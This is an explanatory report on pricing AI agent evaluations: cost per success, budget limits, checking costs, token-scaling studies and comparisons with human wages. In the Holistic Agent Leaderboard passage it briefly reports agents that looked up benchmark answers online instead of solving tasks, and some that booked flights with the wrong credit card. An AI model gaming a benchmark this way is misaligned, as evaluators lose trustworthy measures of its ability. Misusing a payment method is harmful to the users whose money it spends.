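The buyer also has to decide when to give up on an attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, studied this using agents on cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an average attempt at that limit cost about $10 and that every attempt cost less than $60. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent, per attempt. Its average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

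They calculated cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded, which estimates C/R. On difficult tasks, this cost fell and then rose as the limit on each attempt increased. Almost every attempt stops before it can succeed when the limit is very low, so the buyer pays for many failures. With a very high limit, the buyer pays for long runs in which the agent made a fatal mistake early on or is working on something it cannot solve.

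The following invented numbers show the effect. The average spent is below the limit because successful attempts stop early.

| Limit per attempt | Average spent | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.00 | 1% | $200 |
| $10 | $9.40 | 15% | $63 |
| $50 | $39.65 | 30% | $132 |

Increasing the limit from $10 to $50 raises the success rate from 15% to 30%, but it also adds $30.25 to the average cost of an attempt, so each additional success costs about $202. A higher limit lowers the average cost per success only when the additional successes cost less than the current average.

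Stopping at the bottom of the U is economical for someone who can try many times and doesn't care which tasks they solve, but it is a poor choice when testing whether a system can do something dangerous. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let AISI's agents solve about another 8% of its tasks. At the lower limit, the measured cost per success for those tasks would have been infinite.

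AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. An evaluator who calculates the cost at ten different limits and reports the lowest figure will also tend to underestimate the cost, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low partly by chance.

### Paying to check the result

The buyer has to check failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a check costs K, the cost per success becomes

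(C + K)/R

A computer can check a Lean proof for almost nothing, but in the document-sorting project somebody has to compare the finished model's output with the correct labels. Three hours of this at $30 an hour would add $90 to each attempt and bring the expected cost to $6,660. Checking can become the largest expense when attempts are cheap and rarely succeed. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, and an expert charges $20 to check each result, a success costs $2,100 on average, of which $2,000 is for checking.

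Erol and colleagues exclude tool charges and the costs of checking and of retries after technical faults from their main results. Their formula can include these costs if somebody measures them.

A check that accepts some failures makes a system look cheaper than it is. Suppose the check on the document-sorting model accepts every good model but also accepts one bad model in ten. An attempt then passes with probability 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.1), or 32.5%. The buyer expects to stop after about three attempts instead of four, and the expected cost before checking falls from $6,300 to about $5,470. But 23% of the accepted models don't work. The problem is worse when successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about half the accepted results are wrong.

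Automatic scoring of agents has this problem. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to help read the logs of agents on four benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and that some had used the wrong credit card to book flights, which would be a serious error in a real product. Counting a looked-up answer as a success raises R and so lowers the apparent cost of solving the task honestly.

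### Putting a price on mistakes and delay

In many uses, nobody checks an answer before acting on it, and there is no second attempt. Zellinger and Thomson propose a different calculation for these cases. They add up the expected cost of a question as

price of the answer + (price of an error × error rate) + (price of delay × waiting time) + (price of abstaining × share of questions left unanswered)

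The price of an error is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake. By one estimate, it is probably more than $100 for a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, while a minute's delay might cost $1. For a search engine in an online shop, an error might cost only $1, but customers leave if the page is slow.

They also estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis. They assume an average malpractice payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two-thirds of lawsuits, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then

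(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500

which makes the price of an error about $333. This is the price to the doctor or the hospital. Harm to a patient who never sues counts as zero, so a regulator would need a much higher figure.

With a price of error, a buyer can decide whether a more expensive model is worth the money. Ignoring delay, it is worth it when

price of an error > extra cost per answer / reduction in error rate

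If one model costs 2 cents more per answer than another and makes 10 percentage points fewer errors, the break-even price of an error is 20 cents. The better model is worth buying when an error costs more than that. Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models with three others on 500 difficult mathematics questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but made far fewer errors. Their break-even price was 1 cent according to the paper's abstract and 20 cents according to its results section, both very low. It rises to $100 in the results section when waiting costs $10 a minute.

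Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available. That is sensible advice when an answer costs between 1 and 10 cents, as theirs did. It doesn't follow for agents that spend hundreds of dollars per attempt, because an attempt can cost more than a mistake.

They also tested a cheaper arrangement, in which a weaker model answers first and passes the question to a stronger one when its confidence is low. The best first model was Llama 3.1 405B, which did worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but was better at judging whether its answers were right. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have inflated its results, although the researchers think the effect is small.

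Delay also affects how a buyer should retry. Suppose each attempt at the document-sorting project takes a week. A buyer prepared to pay for four attempts can run them one at a time, stopping at the first success, or run all four at once. Both plans have a 68% chance of success. Running the attempts in sequence takes 2.7 weeks and costs about $5,160 on average, because the buyer often stops early, while running them at once takes one week and always costs $6,300. On average, the buyer pays about $1,140 more to save 1.7 weeks, which makes sense if a week's delay costs more than about $660.

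### What evaluators publish

Evaluators most often publish the cost of an attempt and leave readers to work out the cost of a success. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of the larger efforts to report cost, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average.

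The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no rival can beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Readers can use the plot to decide how much they are willing to pay for accuracy. Spending more can also reduce accuracy, as a higher reasoning-effort setting did in most runs.

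In June, the company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a single cost-per-task figure for its Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations and gives half the weight to three tests of agents' work. The company divides the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks in it.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
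| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

The company divides by all tasks, not just the ones a model completed, so this is a cost per attempt. Dividing it by the index score doesn't give a cost per success, because the score isn't a success rate. A fifth of the score comes from a rating based on comparisons between different models' work.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at its normal prices, costs more per task than Claude Opus 4.8. *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026) lists Sonnet 5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. It gives the August costs per task as $2.29 for Sonnet 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. If both models used a similar mix of input and output, Sonnet 5 must have used about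 twice as many tokens per task. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more tokens per task than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

The comparison also depended on the date, because Anthropic sold Sonnet 5 at an introductory price until the end of August. At that price it cost $1.53 per task, less than Opus 4.8. Costs also change when the tasks do. MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* reports that most costs roughly doubled when Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0 of the index, so a reader who compares costs from two versions may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

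### Pricing a success after the fact

People who report an impressive result often give only the cost of the run that produced it. Leaving out the cost of the failed runs can make the figure too low by a factor of hundreds.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for unknown security flaws in widely used software. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic did about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $20 each. Carlini and colleagues warn that the figure of less than $50 "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

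The cost per success depends on what counts as a success. This was the most serious flaw the search found in OpenBSD, and finding one flaw that serious cost about $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost about $500 on average. The $50 would roughly cover repeating the successful run, for someone who already knew which run it was.

Even the $20,000 figure is only a rough guide to the cost of finding another such flaw, because it is based on one success. If the runs were independent, one success in a thousand runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At $20 a run, the cost per success would be between about $3,600 and $790,000.

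Checking the model's reports adds to the cost, and the $20,000 appears to cover only the model's runs. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

The same correction raises the price of the Erdős solutions. GPT-6 Astra's two successes in Epoch AI's first test cost about $230 each. Its 66 failures cost $300 each, so the whole test of Astra cost $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution. Someone who wanted a new solution from that list, and didn't know which two problems Astra could solve, would have had to expect to pay closer to $10,100 than to $230.

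## How measured capability changes with the budget

GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems in a test with a limit of $300 per attempt. A different limit would have given a different result, and evaluators have recently begun to measure how scores change across a wide range of limits.

### What a larger budget pays for

An agent with a larger budget can work for longer, which gives it time to notice a mistake and try something else. A user can also pay for several separate attempts and keep the best one. In both cases, some of the money can pay for checking the work. Checking made a large difference in *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training material for another model. Part of the score depends on how hard the material is for that model, and an agent can learn this only by running the model on a draft. Agents using Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task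 and 0.541 with 180 minutes, because the extra time let them adjust the difficulty.

To measure how spending affects a system's performance, an evaluator has to change the spending limit and keep everything else the same. Comparing cheap runs with expensive ones is a poor substitute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same coding agent with the same model tended to score higher if they used more of their computing allowance (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs), but this may be because an agent carries on for longer when its search is going well. Comparing different models is also a poor method. On a test of defensive security work in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest score with about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models.

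McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, did this with six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, of which they used 12
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects
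- HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors

They added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 short hacking tasks, and the other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The token limit per attempt ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The researchers recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so they could calculate the score at any lower limit from the same runs. This costs much less than rerunning the test at every limit, although the models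 had not planned for the lower limits.

Letting the model answer again raised scores on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. The larger gain is realistic only for a buyer who can check answers along the way, as someone with a Lean proof can. The smaller gain is also overstated, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even one the model later abandoned.

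### One long run or several short ones

The same money can pay for one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the scores for both, keeping the total number of tokens the same and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. For HealthBench, they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens |
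|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten attempts did better on average than one at these totals, but not at smaller ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts overtook the single attempt only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, because an attempt that is too short cannot finish the work. The advantage was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

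Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out how quickly a long run must improve to be worth continuing. They studied tasks with no known best solution, such as making a program run faster. Suppose a buyer makes n independent attempts at such a task, a rival makes m, and each keeps the best. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the buyer wins with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points, so the gain from more attempts is

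400 × log₁₀(n/m)

and ten times as many attempts always gain 400 points. A single long run is the better use of money only while it gains more than this for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 tasks for up to 100 million tokens. Several improved faster than the 400-point line at first, when they could build on their earlier work. With results pooled across tasks, all four were below the line by the largest budgets. On a shape-packing puzzle, an agent using Kimi K2.7 fell below the line at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three runs. Three runs did score 264 points higher than one run and 355 points higher than ten, margins equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of direct comparisons.

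The researchers suspect that agents commit to an approach early and find it harder to abandon as a run goes on. A fresh run can start with a better idea. But it is hard to know in advance how best to divide the budget, because the turning point for this puzzle differed from the one for the group of tasks it came from.

### Plateaus and curves that stop too soon

When a score stops rising as the budget grows, the system may have reached the most it can do, or the test may have stopped it from going further. McFadyen and colleagues compared their results with the scores the models would have had under the limits other evaluators typically use.

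| Benchmark | Typical limit | Limit in this study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks seem to gain little because the comparison starts at a high token limit. AISI reports in its July briefing on the same research that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on both by about 25%. Most of that improvement occurs below the typical limits in the table.

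On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying the small typical token limit by more than 600 barely changed performance. All six models reached a plateau within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. However, the plateau applies only to a single long attempt. Ten short attempts produced at least one above-median answer on 78% of the questions, compared with 50% for one attempt, though a patient would need a way to tell which answer was good.

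A run can also stop improving with most of its budget unused. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts ended this way, with tokens remaining. On TerminalBench, more than a third ran out of tokens. A larger budget might have allowed some of those to succeed, but it would not have helped a model that kept repeating its answer unless something made it try a different approach.

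Whether a curve has plateaued also depends on the definition of a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve flat if it rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. On TerminalBench, that is a gain of less than 0.3 points between 5 and 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens by this test, but the test is sensitive to very small differences. With 86 tasks and five attempts at each, one additional success counts as a plateau and two count as continued growth.

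Other tests show both kinds of flat result. In *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose to the second-highest setting, but did not improve further at the highest. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing from a larger budget on a set of hacking tasks, but its runs had a low cap, so the result applies only to budgets below that cap.

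Continued growth is clearest on AISI's own hacking tasks, where all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and that about 8% of the tasks were first solved at between 10 and 50 million tokens. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

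### Newer models gain more

AISI converts its results on the hacking tasks into a time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time of the briefing, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14.

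Almost anyone who wants to break into a computer could easily afford the larger budget. In AISI's earlier study of hacking tasks, an average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10. At the same rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about 50 cents. The models in the later study may have had different prices, but raising the horizon from 40 minutes to four hours probably cost around $10 more per attempt.

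The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. An evaluator who keeps the same small token limit each year will therefore underestimate the rate of progress as well as current capability.

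Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI compared how long 289 tasks take a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, and found a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. This means that if a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise more steeply than the power law, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude. The relationship may not hold outside hacking and programming.

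Another reason is that older models could not use a large budget well. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors. AISI found that models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed.

McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. They could measure all three on six of the seven benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six, greater reliability on five and greater efficiency on four, with no clear change in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. This pattern broadly held on tasks that every model could solve,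 so it isn't simply a result of newer models taking on harder tasks.

For a buyer, the main benefit of a newer model was therefore that it could do more with a large budget. Newer models didn't consistently need fewer tokens to do the same work, although falling token prices may make that work cheaper anyway. AISI also found that newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

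### A test with a limit in dollars

Most of these studies set limits in tokens, but Epoch AI's test on the Erdős problems set one in dollars. A dollar limit can be hard to apply. OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra when Epoch AI ran the test, so Epoch AI's software counted spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so the attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually used $545 to $572.

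This accidentally gives results at two limits. At the higher limit, Astra also disproved problem 1, for $405, and the test cost about $37,000 instead of about $20,000. Raising the limit therefore added about $17,000 for one more solution, compared with about $10,100 for each of the first two. One solution is too few to establish a trend. Also, when Astra had spent $300, the tool that reported its budget showed only about $160, so Astra may have paced itself differently than it would have with a true $300 limit.

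Epoch AI's further attempts used larger budgets and different setups. The table combines them with the original test and shows how many attempts produced a solution within a given cost.

| Problem | Attempts | $100 | $200 | $300 | $700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

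A limit of $300 was enough for every attempt at problems 74 and 126 to succeed, but it was too low for the success rate on the other three to start rising. A limit of $100 would have made problem 126 look as unsolvable as problem 571.

The original test and the further attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Much of that money went on problems that Astra never solved. Of the 63 unsolved problems, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. The total also includes the cost of solving problems 74 and 126 again, so the $44,000 average isn't a good estimate of what the next solution would cost.

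### From "failed at $B" to "cannot do it for $B"

A failed test supports an inability claim only with some further assumptions. The argument has to run like this:

1. The system made n attempts at task X, spending up to $B on each, and all of them failed.
2. There were enough attempts to rule out bad luck.
3. No better harness or tools were available to someone with $B.
4. No better way of dividing up the $B was available either.
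5. So the system cannot do X for $B, with a probability of success above p.

**Number of attempts.** To rule out a success rate of p or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs n independent failures, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. One failure rules out only success rates above 95%, and five rule out rates above 45%. Ruling out rates of 5% or more takes 59 failures. At $300 per attempt, that would cost $17,700 for one Erdős problem and about $1.2 million for all 68.

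Pooling the problems gives a tighter limit on the success rate, but only on the average across problems. If the 172 failures were independent attempts with a common success rate, they would limit that rate to about 1.7%. But the rate surely varies between problems, and Astra could have a low average and still solve one problem a third of the time, so someone worried about a single dangerous task needs evidence about that task.

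A weak harness can make a capable model fail, sometimes by using up the budget. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares the Codex harness with Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench. Much of the gap between them disappeared when agents had more time, so a test with a short time limit would partly have measured the speed of the harness.

Epoch AI gave its agents helper agents and a library of papers, although neither had improved results on another set of open problems. The requirement to write a proof in Lean was probably a greater obstacle. An OpenAI model's ordinary proof for a different Erdős problem was 18 pages long. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it had to prove a known result that the Lean library lacked. An agent could spend $200 of its $300 finding the right argument and have too little left to write it in Lean. The test therefore supports a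 claim about producing Lean proofs for $300, but is much weaker evidence that Astra cannot find the underlying mathematics.

In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI announcement from before Epoch AI's test. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find ten new results would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which would be about $400 per result at Astra's prices. The model wrote the Lean proofs afterwards. OpenAI's Noam Brown added that the company had failed on other major problems but hadn't spent much on each.

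OpenAI's October release supports the same conclusion with a different model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and did not say which ones the model failed to solve, so the three-hour average covers only the solved problems.

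Results depend on how the budget is spent. In Epoch AI's data on problem 74, two of six attempts succeeded within $100, and all six succeeded within $300. A buyer with $300 would therefore do better with a single run than with three separate $100 runs, which would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. On the shape-packing puzzle, dividing a large budget among three runs worked better. An evaluator who tries only one division may pick the wrong one. The buyer could also spend part of the money on a dataset or an hour of a mathematician's time.

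A claim that a system can't do a task for $B is safer if the system also fails with much more than $B. Because of a pricing mistake by Epoch AI, Astra's 65 unsuccessful attempts had nearly twice the intended budget of $300. They are therefore better evidence about what Astra can do for $300 than attempts stopped at exactly $300 would have been. The larger budget guards against small errors in the limit or the harness, but a completely different method might still succeed for $300.

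Inferring capability from a success requires none of these assumptions. One verified proof that cost $47 shows that Astra can sometimes solve problem 74 for that amount, even if the harness was poor and the money was badly spent.

### Paying for the evidence

Testing at large budgets may be too expensive for most evaluators. Even if a single attempt is cheap, a benchmark has many tasks and each needs several attempts. AISI says that some evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens, and that rapid model releases leave less time to run them.

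AISI is working on two ways to reduce the expense of testing, one of which is to define a minimum informative budget for each test. It would do this by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing, after which spending more would add little. Such a budget could save an evaluator money on HealthBench, for example, where the plateau comes early.

A score can stay flat as the budget grows and then rise. A model that completes no attacks on The Last Ones with either 10 million or 20 million tokens appears to have levelled off at zero. Counting the steps it completes, as AISI does, gives some indication that it is getting closer. A minimum budget also goes out of date. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving with larger budgets, so a limit chosen for the oldest models would have been too low for the later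 ones.

AISI also suggests forecasting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 48% at 500 million tokens, and an evaluator could estimate this without paying for a run that long.

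Small samples make such forecasts unreliable. With 100 attempts and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, almost as large as the gain from doubling the budget. A straight line also cannot predict where a plateau will begin, and extending it far enough gives a success rate above 100%. AISI lists whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones as an open question.

Evaluators usually don't publish the limit, though doing so takes no extra work. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards that gave results on the five main benchmarks. They found no token limit in 69% of them and no cost limit in 93%.

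## Comparing AI spending with human spending

Epoch AI's first test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $10,100 for each Erdős problem solved. That is cheap if a mathematician would need a year to find such a proof, but expensive if a good student would need a week. The usual comparison is with the cost of paying people to do the same work, because the buyer would otherwise hire them.

The comparison also matters when judging how dangerous an agent is. If an agent can do a harmful task for $5,000 and a competent programmer could do it for $500, the agent adds little to what its user could already do, unless programmers would refuse the job.

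A human yardstick may also help an evaluator predict how an agent will do on new tasks. METR points out in its note on metrics that if an agent's time horizon were the same for every kind of work, an evaluator could make this prediction from how long people take on the task. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found that it can differ by a large factor between subject areas and between groups of people used for comparison.

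### Three measures

Write s_A(x) for an agent's score curve and s_H(x) for a person's, with x in dollars for both.

Human-relative cost compares what the two must spend to reach a chosen score s*:

human-relative cost = human's cost of reaching s* / agent's cost of reaching s*

A value of 5 means that the person costs five times as much.

Hourly cost applies to agents with a measured time horizon:

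hourly cost = cost of one attempt at a task as long as the time horizon / time horizon

An agent's hourly cost is the amount it spends on a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it, however long the agent takes. If an agent spends $20 attempting a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, which can be compared with a person's hourly wage.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person:

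expenditure horizon = largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

In the following invented example, a person scores one point for every $100 spent, and the agent's score is half the square root of the number of dollars spent.

| Budget | Agent's score | Person's score | Person's cost of matching the agent | Human-relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 1 | $500 | 5 |
| $625 | 12.5 | 6.25 | $1,250 | 2 |
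| $2,500 | 25 | 25 | $2,500 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 100 | $5,000 | 0.5 |

The expenditure horizon is $2,500. The human-relative cost falls from 5 to 0.5 as the score rises, so a claim that the agent is five times cheaper is incomplete without the score at which it holds.

A buyer who can hire both should stop paying for the agent well before $2,500. Up to $625, each extra dollar buys more from the agent than from the person, and after that it buys less. METR's note defines the expenditure saving as the most that an agent can save in this way:

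expenditure saving = largest value of (human's cost of reaching s_A(x) − x)

Here it is $1,250 − $625 = $625, a quarter of the expenditure horizon. The calculation assumes that a person who takes over from the agent progresses as quickly as before.

An agent can beat a person at $100 and lose at $10,000, even though the buyer could spend the larger sum on a hundred $100 runs. METR's July 2026 study of the expenditure horizon explains this with a comparison to picking apples. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it finds them quickly, and a second run has few left to find. A person works more slowly but can find more kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach more of the tree.

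### Are hourly costs rising?

METR's time horizons show the longest tasks that each new model can do, and people often extend the trend to predict when AI will do a week's or a year's work. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the trend leaves out what the work costs. If the length of tasks and the cost of attempting them both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the length, the newest models become less competitive with people even as their time horizons grow.

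Ord worked from a METR chart that plotted time horizon against spending for several models. On that chart, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. METR could not simply give Ord the cost of its tests, because it runs each model until its performance levels off, and sometimes far past that point. The total can therefore be many times what was needed to get the result.

Ord found each model's lowest hourly cost, which ranged from $0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. All were well below the human rate, but costs rose steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour when its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour.

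An attempt by o3 at a task of that length therefore cost about $525 and had a 50% chance of success, while the engineer would have charged $180. If the buyer could recognize failures and retry, and the attempts were independent, each success would cost about $1,050 on average.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest points and near their plateaus. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and concluded that practical uses of agents would lag further and further behind the time-horizon trend.

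The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Ord compared a few models with one another but did not plot hourly cost against release date, which he listed as future work. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI. METR's prices for the OpenAI models seemed to be estimates based on an older model, o1, and the true costs might be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap. If o3's true cost were a third of the $350 estimate, it would be just below the human rate, so Ord warned against relying heavily on that comparison.

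Some models also didn't submit answers until their budget was nearly spent. Their curves look flat and then jump at the end, which makes it hard to say where a plateau begins.

### Bigger tasks and bigger shares of the human cost

The cost of running an agent can rise because the agent is doing larger tasks, or because it is spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates these two causes.

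Suppose a task that would cost $20 with a person costs $2 with an old model, and a task that would cost $200 with a person costs $20 with a new model. The bill is ten times higher, but both models cost a tenth as much as a person, and developers could repeat this kind of progress indefinitely without making AI uncompetitive. If the $200 task instead costs $100 with the new model, part of the model's success comes from the increase in spending from a tenth of the human cost to half, and doubling that share once more would make the model as expensive as a person.

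Greenblatt suspects that most AI progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar share of the human cost. He thinks some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were exceptions that probably came from spending much more relative to the human cost. His curves use made-up data, so they illustrate the two kinds of progress but are not evidence of which one occurred.

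Ord replied that even when a newer model is better at every budget, its lowest hourly cost can be higher than its predecessor's. He accepted Greenblatt's objection that METR's curves probably overstate the cost of short horizons, because METR based them on what agents had achieved partway through long runs instead of running agents on small budgets.

Another set of METR figures looks much more favorable to AI. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of each successful run with the pay of an engineer earning $143.61 an hour, a rate they calculated from average Google salaries at one level of seniority. In over four-fifths of these runs, the agent cost less than a tenth as much as the engineer would have, or less than about $14 an hour in Ord's terms.

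The two findings are compatible. Successful runs are mostly on tasks well within a model's ability. Ord also found low costs for such tasks, and his highest figures are for tasks at the limit of a model's ability. More than a third of the tasks in the METR paper take a person 30 seconds or less. The METR paper's cost figure also leaves out failed runs. If half of all runs failed, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost a fifth of the human cost instead of a tenth. The paper's chart of success against cost omits o3, the model Ord found most expensive.

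Ord's comparison also uses each model's price when it was new. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that all the models in his analysis were state of the art at release, so the analysis misses how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Falling prices affect how long a high cost lasts, but someone who needs the longest tasks done now still pays it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord said he would not be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising partly through higher spending, because a test that ignores cost may not show that costs are rising very fast. He expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later.

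### Which person to compare with

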